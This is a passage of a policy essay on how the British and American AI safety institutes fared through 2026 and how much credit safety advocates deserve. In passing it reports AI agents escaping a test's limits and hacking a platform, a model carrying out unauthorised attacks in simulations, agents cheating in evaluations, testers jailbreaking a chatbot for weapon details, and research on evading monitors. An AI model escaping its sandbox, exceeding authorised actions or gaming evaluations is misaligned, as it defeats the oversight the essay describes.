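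Neither law passed. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, an opinion piece from inside the party, blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill. In the summer of 2026, oliritchie was still calling for one in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute had no legal power to make companies share their models.

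The case for a law had meanwhile become easier to make. In 2024, as oliritchie concedes, it relied heavily on what AI might one day be able to do. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

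Alarm was probably not enough to produce regulation, since Britain still had none by then. This fits Leicht's observation that new institutions meet much less resistance than new rules. Safety advocates had wanted both but got only a new institution, which was also the only one of the two that the AI companies had endorsed.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle promised that its work "won't change".

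Both statements were roughly true. The table compares the four areas the government set out for the institute in November 2023 with its work after the name change, based mainly on the AI Security Institute's list of publications.

| Area in November 2023 | Work after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and attackers | Expanded, with a new team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office |
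| Effects on society | No focus on bias, but studies of political persuasion, chatbots' effect on voters and productivity at work |
| Strength of safeguards | Continued, with new ways of breaking the best-defended models |
| Loss of human control | Expanded, with a test of self-replication, grants for alignment research and work on monitoring AI agents |

The last row matters most for the safety community's claim to credit. A government that wanted to turn the institute into an ordinary cybersecurity unit could have used the new name to drop the subject, but Kyle defended it in a letter to Onwurah ten days after the announcement. Kyle (2025) cited Yoshua Bengio's international report and wrote that risks might come not only from people misusing AI models but "from the models themselves".

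In spring 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether AI models can replicate themselves, an ability ARC Evals had tested for earlier. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. The partners included Canada's institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. In DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Kyle said alignment had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one". By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects.

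The institute also researches control, which means overseeing AI systems well enough to prevent harm even if they are somewhat misaligned. In July 2026 it described its attempts to get past the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. In 2023, hardly anyone outside a few companies and nonprofits had worked on this problem.

The institute gave up a smaller part of its work, though not a trivial one. Ministers had promised at the start that its work on society would include bias. In his letter, Kyle passed bias to other programmes in the department, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. This was a setback for the critics who had complained in 2023 that the taskforce neglected present harms. But bias had not been prominent in the institute's testing before then. When Ilott and Leung listed its main tests in November 2024, they mentioned "impacts on society"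 last and did not mention bias.

Kyle said the new name was closer to what the public expected of such a body. He may also have been thinking of the US government. The institute had never policed speech, so a promise not to focus on it makes more sense as a message to American conservatives, some of whom had called AI safety standards a plan for censorship. No published document confirms this motive, but if so, ministers protected the institute's work by changing how they described it.

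### What the institute had become by 2026

The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its technical team numbered just over 30 in May 2024, so it has more than tripled under Labour. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart. The institute had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by July 2026, when its department published its annual report (DSIT, 2026), and it has tested others since.

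These figures show that the organisation survived, but not that its tests changed anything. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a better idea of the tests' effect. Its reporter watched four experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The team had also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the companies, which try to fix them and report back.

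The institute has some influence over what companies release, at least when they agree that something is a flaw, but it cannot make them fix a flaw or delay a model. The New York Times also reported that the institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained, though the institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development. Both could be true if companies explain their safety measures but keep their training methods secret.

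The UK institute's most visible success came in April 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that people would use it to attack computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), written by two ministers, warned business leaders that month that new models could find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to spot. In June a minister boasted in the House of Lords that the institute had seen both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release.

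### The loss of access in September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

Three weeks later the problem affected a second company. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House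 wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gives the American explanation that officials wanted to make sure their own systems were secure before partners saw the models.

The official who gave this explanation said it had been the policy for "every new frontier model". But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the beginning of the month, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American testers had finished with the model first. It is also unclear whether the White House was behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 or the company made it alone. British officials suspected a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies.

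Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, played down the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He pointed out that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra and was still in daily contact with companies including Anthropic. He argued that it still saw a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

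This was a reasonable answer about capabilities, since the leading companies' models often improve in similar ways. It was weaker on safeguards, because a test of OpenAI's protections reveals little about Anthropic's. The institute also could not wait and test the models as a customer. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, about a cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organisations, explains that the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled, which a company has to arrange.

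On 28 September, in the middle of the dispute, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It had not become more deferential to protect its remaining access. If it had cared only about pleasing companies, it would probably have published the finding at another time.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn its request, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would keep its early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without early access, starting from Politico's report. The count is 40 days if it starts from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

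Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### Why goodwill was not enough

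The institute's access goes back to promises that three companies made to Sunak in 2023. Companies had good reasons to keep those promises. They got free testing by experts, some of whom knew about weapons and intelligence, and they could tell customers and politicians that a government had examined their models. Cooperating was easy as long as nobody objected.

The weakness of the arrangement is that a company can stop at any time without penalty, so it fails as soon as somebody more important to the company asks it to stop. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the American government is far more important than the British one. Earlier in 2026, the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In September the two companies may have valued the institute as much as ever, but that could not help it once the American government had asked them to wait.

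Personal ties did not stop Anthropic from withholding Mythos 5.1 either. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit and later advised a prime minister on AI, had just taken a global lobbying job at the company. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah complained that he meant to keep chairing ARIA, a public research agency that funds AI work, at the same time.

The promised law would probably have prevented only part of the dispute. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before they offer it to British customers. Such a rule would have covered Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models released on 22 September. The companies would then have had to delay their British launches or ask Washington for permission to share the models, and British ministers would have had something to bargain with. But the rule would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic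 was not offering it to anyone in Britain. Companies may increasingly restrict their most dangerous models in this way.

A statutory footing would have done more to strengthen the organisation than to improve its access. It might also have clarified whom the institute answers to. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and got no answer until that week, and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

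### The directors' letter and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. Their letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), appeared on the institute's website the next day at the prime minister's request. The directors were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months.

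The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their main conclusion. They believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". Current safety techniques had significant limitations, and there was "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

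Burnham read the conclusion to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. He wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for it:

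- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

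This is good evidence that the institute's original purpose survived. Under a third prime minister, and with "security" in its name, the institute was still warning about loss of control, and its warning reached the top of government. The community that introduced this subject to British policy deserves some credit for that.

The claim has limits, because by then Burnham had many other reasons to worry. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that in September an Anthropic safety researcher publicly put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. In the week before the hearing, a cyberattack disrupted Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote to him. Even without an institute, a prime minister would very likely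 have said something about AI that autumn.

But without the institute, Burnham would have depended more on what the companies told him. When Sunak became alarmed in May 2023, the chief executives of three AI companies were among his main sources. Burnham could also ask public employees who had tested the companies' products. Those employees had an interest too, since a warning about AI makes an AI institute look more important, but they had less to gain from the answer than the companies did.

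The Compact has not yet given the institute more power over companies. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them independent testing, which is close to what Sunak had asked for. The United States belongs to the G20, and in September Donald Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### What protected the institute

The founders deliberately hired specialists who were hard to replace, and the AI Security Institute still describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government". Most of its staff can earn up to £145,000, and The New York Times found that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A minister who closed the institute would have struggled to rebuild such a team. Some of its early leaders also became advisers to later governments. In August 2025 Starmer made Leung, who had worked at GovAI, his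 AI adviser while she kept her post at the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

The founders also deliberately tied the institute to the security services by putting national security officials on its first advisory board. By 2026 Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, had served as interim director. These ties made it easy for Kyle to describe the institute as a security body when "safety" became an awkward word. If Britain had built a testing body around the AI Council's concerns, such as bias, his new definition would have excluded much of its work. The safety community's choice of subject therefore helped the institute last, though security officials might well have chosen weapons and cyberattacks without the community's advice.

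Support from both parties owed more to circumstances. Labour had campaigned for stricter rules than Sunak's, so it had little reason to attack a body he had presented as a first step. Businesses also had little reason to lobby against the institute because it had no regulatory power, but Sunak had not left out those powers with a Labour government in mind. Still, the continuity of people is striking. Hogarth was still chair in 2026, and de Zoete, who had led the work on the Bletchley summit as Sunak's adviser, was running the institute under Burnham.

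Labour did not need the institute's money for its economic plans either. In November 2025 it set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. The unit's purpose was much like the original purpose of the 2023 taskforce, with a budget up to five times as large. Sunak's ministers had separated safety from that kind of work when they founded the institute, which made it easier for their successors to expand one without taking money from the other.

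The institute was useful to ministers partly because its founders wanted it to inform governments rather than publish for other researchers. It became far more useful as models became more dangerous, which nobody in Whitehall controlled. It also gave Britain something to offer in diplomacy. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) describe early access to models as an aid to national security and growth, and they count more than 12,500 jobs in the British industry that tests and checks AI systems. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, so their assessment is friendly, but ministers seem to have shared it. When the institute lost its access in September, they lobbied Washington to get it back.

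As a rough guess, a British testing institute founded without the safety community would have had a 60 percent chance of lasting as a separate body until the end of 2026, compared with perhaps 85 percent for the actual institute. Most of the difference comes from the specialist staff. The chance that such an institute would still be working on loss of control would have been much lower, at least until the events of 2026 made the subject hard to avoid.

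## The American institute under the Trump administration

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump repealed the executive order that had given the US institute its duties. Almost two years later the institute, under its third name, was still testing frontier models inside the Commerce Department. But by then it had no permanent director, published very little and played only a small part in the government's largest decisions about AI models.

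### What the repeal removed

The repeal ended the rules that made companies report on their largest models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* calls these rules the only existing federal framework. The repeal did not end the institute, because the Commerce Department had created it, not the order. A new commerce secretary could close or keep the institute.

Leicht had warned that safety advocates endangered the institute by tying it to contentious policy. He was about half right. The binding rules on companies ended immediately, but the institute, which imposed no requirements on anyone, survived.

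For some months the institute's future looked doubtful. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, and most of the staff were still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss. The administration also left the institute out of the Paris summit that month. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned new name kept the word "safety" and that a draft announcement left the institute's duties largely unchanged.

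In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Despite this complaint, the institute would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies, test their models and help to write guidelines. Lutnick also gave it two nationalist duties, which were to examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

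More importantly, Lutnick left out models that might evade human control by deceiving people, which Biden had included in his definition of the models of concern. Lutnick told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and he mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. Within five months, the wording that safety advocates could most clearly claim as their own was gone, while the subjects that security officials would have chosen anyway remained.

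The staff continued some work on the subject, publishing research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. This is closely related to the question of whether a model will deceive its testers. Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Testing under the new name

By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. Some of the work took place in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies who belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce. The institute also published assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

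On 5 May the institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute now had agreements with five of the most important American developers, up from two under Biden, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

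Days later the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web reported that officials had told staff to take the page down without telling them why. Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves lapsed, but by then the institute was losing a fight among several parts of the government over who should test AI models.

### The removal of Collin Burns

The institute needed a director in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he held the job for just four days.

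A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided, while he was still going through onboarding, to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a more specific explanation from The Washington Post, that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic.

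That background was a liability in the spring of 2026. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no such history. He had a doctorate in neuroscience and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

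### The June order and the end of public reports

On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order that would have given the institute a formal mandate, saying he worried that it could weaken America's advantage. Allies of the AI industry inside the administration had lobbied against the order. On 2 June he signed a different order, asking the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models could do in cyberattacks. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

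The institute had been testing unreleased models for almost two years. Some officials thought Trump had given its work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June. The Journal also reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. The officials were concerned that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

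There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, but publishing was one of the few ways the institute could exert influence. It could not order a company to fix anything, and a classified finding puts no public pressure on anyone. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the institute publish as much as possible, noting that its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

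The ban had exceptions. In July the institute and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The institute also released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had come out a week after the Journal's report. Both exceptions were for Chinese models, so the ban seems to have mainly affected American ones. The reports on Chinese models also covered less than before. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick to complain that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had specifically asked the institute to study both.

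### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The government feared that foreign intelligence services would use the models for cyberattacks. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

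This was the most drastic thing the American government had done to an AI model. It was done by the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) does not put the department's own testers at the centre of the decision. Amazon had taken its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for testing. Lutnick signed the letter, Fall held technical meetings, and Bessent and Cairncross clashed over how far the Treasury should be involved.

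According to Transformer, the institute had apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline, but the results seem to have had little effect. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the outlet's view that the institute deserves more power is unsurprising. But its account of who made the decision agrees with Axios'. Fall had a larger role afterwards. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he was behind the talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access.

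LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the government was caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI. If so, either the American institute had missed the problem that alarmed Amazon, or it had found the problem and nobody senior had listened. The companies' safety documents give some support to the first possibility. According to Transformer, the documents for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. But companies could not publish classified findings, so the American institute may have found more than these documents show.

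The institute also had a peripheral role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the participants included the Commerce Department but not the institute.

### No director and another name

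Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. But in April the department had introduced Fall as the next director and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over the institute as well. He was still doing both jobs in November, when the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the institute as lacking a permanent leader.

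Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that in September Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The institute was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a change that had little to do with the institute itself. The list of tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word Lutnick's from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Safety researchers had used "superintelligence" for years to mean the kind of system they feared most, so by coincidence the name now sounds more like their concerns than it has since 2025.

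The new line of command mattered more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, around the time of the Burns affair, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to where the administration decided AI policy.

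By November, officials at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics feared that the president's staff would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, and the attention and money would help an office that the cabinet had mostly ignored in June a great deal. But informal arrangements depend on particular people, and one of the two men supervising the institute, Cairncross, was gone within weeks. The White House named an acting replacement for him on 19 November, according to ANI's *Kirsten A. Davies Named Acting Head of Office of National Cyber Director*.

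### An eighth of the British budget, or about a sixth

Published figures for the institute's budget differ. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and says Britain has almost six times as much.

The two comparisons with Britain differ because only one includes a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute for the 2026 fiscal year, and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, adds $5 million a year. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million. The British institute's £66 million is worth roughly that much.

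The lower figure is a better measure of Congress's commitment, and the higher one of what the institute can do this year. By either figure, the United States spends far less on its institute than Britain does, even though most of the leading AI companies are American. According to Transformer, the British institute also has more than three times as many staff. Other American agencies also test models, and their budgets for this are mostly secret, so the gap between the two governments is probably smaller than the gap between the two institutes.

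### Why the institute survived

The administration decided to keep the institute in the first half of 2025. Mythos can't explain that decision, because Anthropic announced it about ten months after Lutnick had given the institute its new name and tasks. Mythos did revive official interest in testing, as the Miami Herald reported in May 2026. Alarming models and incidents can explain why the institute gained agreements and supporters in Congress in 2026, but not why the administration had kept it the year before.

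National security is a better explanation. Lutnick kept the work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and added the study of Chinese models. An administration preoccupied with China could support all of this even though it disliked the word "safety".

In 2026, however, the security argument for testing AI models began to work against the institute, because intelligence agencies and the military have a strong claim to do security work. The national cyber director's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, and in June Trump gave the classified measurement of cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency. Although usefulness for security can explain why the government kept testing models, it can't explain why a civilian office was kept to do it.

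For companies that expect someone to examine their models, a small civilian office with no legal powers is about the least demanding examiner available, which helps to explain support for the institute. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials argued that firms would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. Lutnick had described the institute as industry's main point of contact in the government. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger institute in June 2026, a week before the halt on reports became known.

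There is less evidence that companies saved the institute in 2025. Their agreements and statements of support come mostly from the following year, when they were worried about the NSA. Their support also had limits. It did not stop the White House from silencing the institute, and industry allies helped block the May order that would have strengthened it.

Closing the institute would also have achieved little, which probably mattered as much as any of these reasons. It cost $10 million and had no power to compel anyone, so closing it would have saved almost nothing and freed no company from a burden. NIST also had its own instructions from Congress to work on AI risk, which no president could repeal alone. If Lutnick had shut the institute, other parts of NIST would have had to do some of its work. Renaming it allowed the administration to announce a break with Biden while keeping the testers.

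### Whether the ties to the safety community hurt it

Burns's removal is the clearest case of such a connection harming the institute. The institute lost a director with direct experience of frontier models, got a replacement without that experience, and then had no director of its own. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, and the Post's account suggests the same. The Commerce Department has not confirmed this explanation.

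Hostility to Anthropic is not quite the same as hostility to AI safety, however. Christiano, the official most closely associated with the safety community, kept his post through the change of president, the institute's renaming and the Burns affair. The obvious difference is that Burns, who like Christiano had worked at OpenAI, had also worked at Anthropic, which was then in a public fight with the Pentagon.

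The distinction is not perfect. Christiano already had his job and ran a technical programme, whereas Burns would have been the public face of the institute, and officials may apply a stricter test to directors. Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's terms for reasons that many safety advocates share. Still, the White House left Christiano in place even though he was the easiest effective altruist to find, which suggests that it was not looking for them.

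The word "safety" was itself a liability. The administration removed it from the institute's name in 2025. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the word had since been dropped from the name of the institute's partner body, a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium kept a group on chemical and biological security and even one on bias, so its name, like the institute's, changed more than its work did.

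Any damage to recruitment is less visible but may last longer. Many of the few people who can do the institute's work have had jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the nonprofits around them. If a past job at one of those companies can end an appointment in four days, good candidates will hesitate to apply. This may be one reason why a search that was supposed to take weeks had found nobody by November.

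Advocates therefore deserve little credit or blame for whether the institute lasted. As a rough guess, an American testing office founded without the safety community would have had about the same chance of surviving to the end of 2026 as the real one, perhaps 80 percent. The things that protected the institute, such as its work on weapons, its small budget and its place inside NIST, did not depend on advocates. They deserve more credit for its technical quality. Transformer describes the institute's staff as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Christiano as the example.

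### The bills in Congress

The institute had support from both parties in Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write it into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule capped the sum at $20 million. An annual budget of $20 million would be a third more than the institute had in 2026, counting the loan, but less than a quarter of the British institute's budget.

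Obernolte had also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it included the text of an older bipartisan bill that would give the institute a legal basis and a director chosen by the commerce secretary. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, a step most Democrats would not accept.

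| Proposal | Effect on the institute | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal basis inside NIST, $20 million a year, and a study of whether to move it | Approved by the House science committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million, a place in the Commerce Department outside NIST, and power to license independent auditors of AI models | Discussion draft, stalled over state laws |
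| American AI Security Act | None directly; the NSA would review models before release, under rules from the Commerce Department | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |

None of these was law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was also reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so even the one with unanimous support in committee would have to be reintroduced.

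The institute could lose out to the NSA even if Congress takes testing seriously. The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make reviews of AI models compulsory, which safety advocates have long asked for. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, companies would have to give the NSA their models and details of their training, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not loss of human control.

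A legal basis would also have prevented less of what happened in 2026 than its supporters suggest. It would stop a president or secretary from closing the institute alone. But a commerce secretary who can appoint the director can usually find a way to replace one after four days, and a law that requires the institute to test models does not oblige the White House to read the results. To protect the institute from a year like 2026, Congress would also have to require it to publish its findings, or require someone to wait for them before deciding.

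## What the cases share and how the credit has been counted

In the table below, "strong" means documents or named people link safety advocates to a result and no rival explanation fits as well. "Some" means there is a link but also a serious rival explanation. "Weak" means there is little evidence either way, and "against" means the evidence points to somebody else. A dash means the question does not arise.

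| Case | Whether it exists | When it began | What it works on | Who staffs it | Whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI policy, early 2023 | Against | Against | Weak | Weak | – |
| UK institute's founding | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | – |
| Bletchley summit | Weak | Against | Some | Some | Weak |
| US institute's founding | Weak | Against | Some | Some | – |
| Seoul company commitments | Weak | Against | Strong | – | Weak |
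| International network | Some, through the institutes | Against | Weak | Some, through the institutes | Weak |
| UK institute since July 2024 | – | – | Some | Some | Some |
| US institute since January 2025 | – | – | Weak | Some | Against |

Advocates have the strongest claim to credit for the institutes' work and staff. Whether and when governments acted depended mostly on ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak and the dates of summits. The main exception is the UK institute, which advocates probably brought forward by a year or two.

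This is roughly what one would expect from a small community with rare skills. It could not make a prime minister care about AI, but once he did, it had tests and people to run them. The pattern may also partly reflect which evidence survives. Anyone can trace an odd phrase like "autonomous replication and adaptation" to METR when ministers repeat it, but a conversation that persuades an official to act three months sooner leaves no such trace. Advocates may therefore have affected dates and decisions more than the table suggests.

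### The same people in different cases

The rows in the table are far from independent. Paul Christiano co-founded the organisation that METR grew out of, advised the British taskforce, supplied much of the design for the Seoul commitments and became head of AI safety at the US institute. METR's tests also shaped the UK institute's first plans. If a handful of people had made different career choices a few years earlier, several entries would probably be lower.

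Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how close the ties are. METR has hired from the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder.

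Any small field would look much the same, so this pattern is weak evidence of a plot. David Krueger, the professor who first proposed the extinction statement, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered such research "very fringe". A government hiring in 2023 therefore had few other places to look. This supports the advocates' claim on staffing, but only for that period. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. A government founding an institute now could choose from far more people, though many of them would still have trained on the same donors' money.

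The closeness also has a drawback. Transformer quotes researchers who worry that a tight-knit group may read too much into signs that AI models are scheming. If the group had picked the wrong dangers to test for, Britain and the United States could both have copied its mistake. It seems to have picked fairly well, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did escape the limits of a test.

### London, Washington and what lasted

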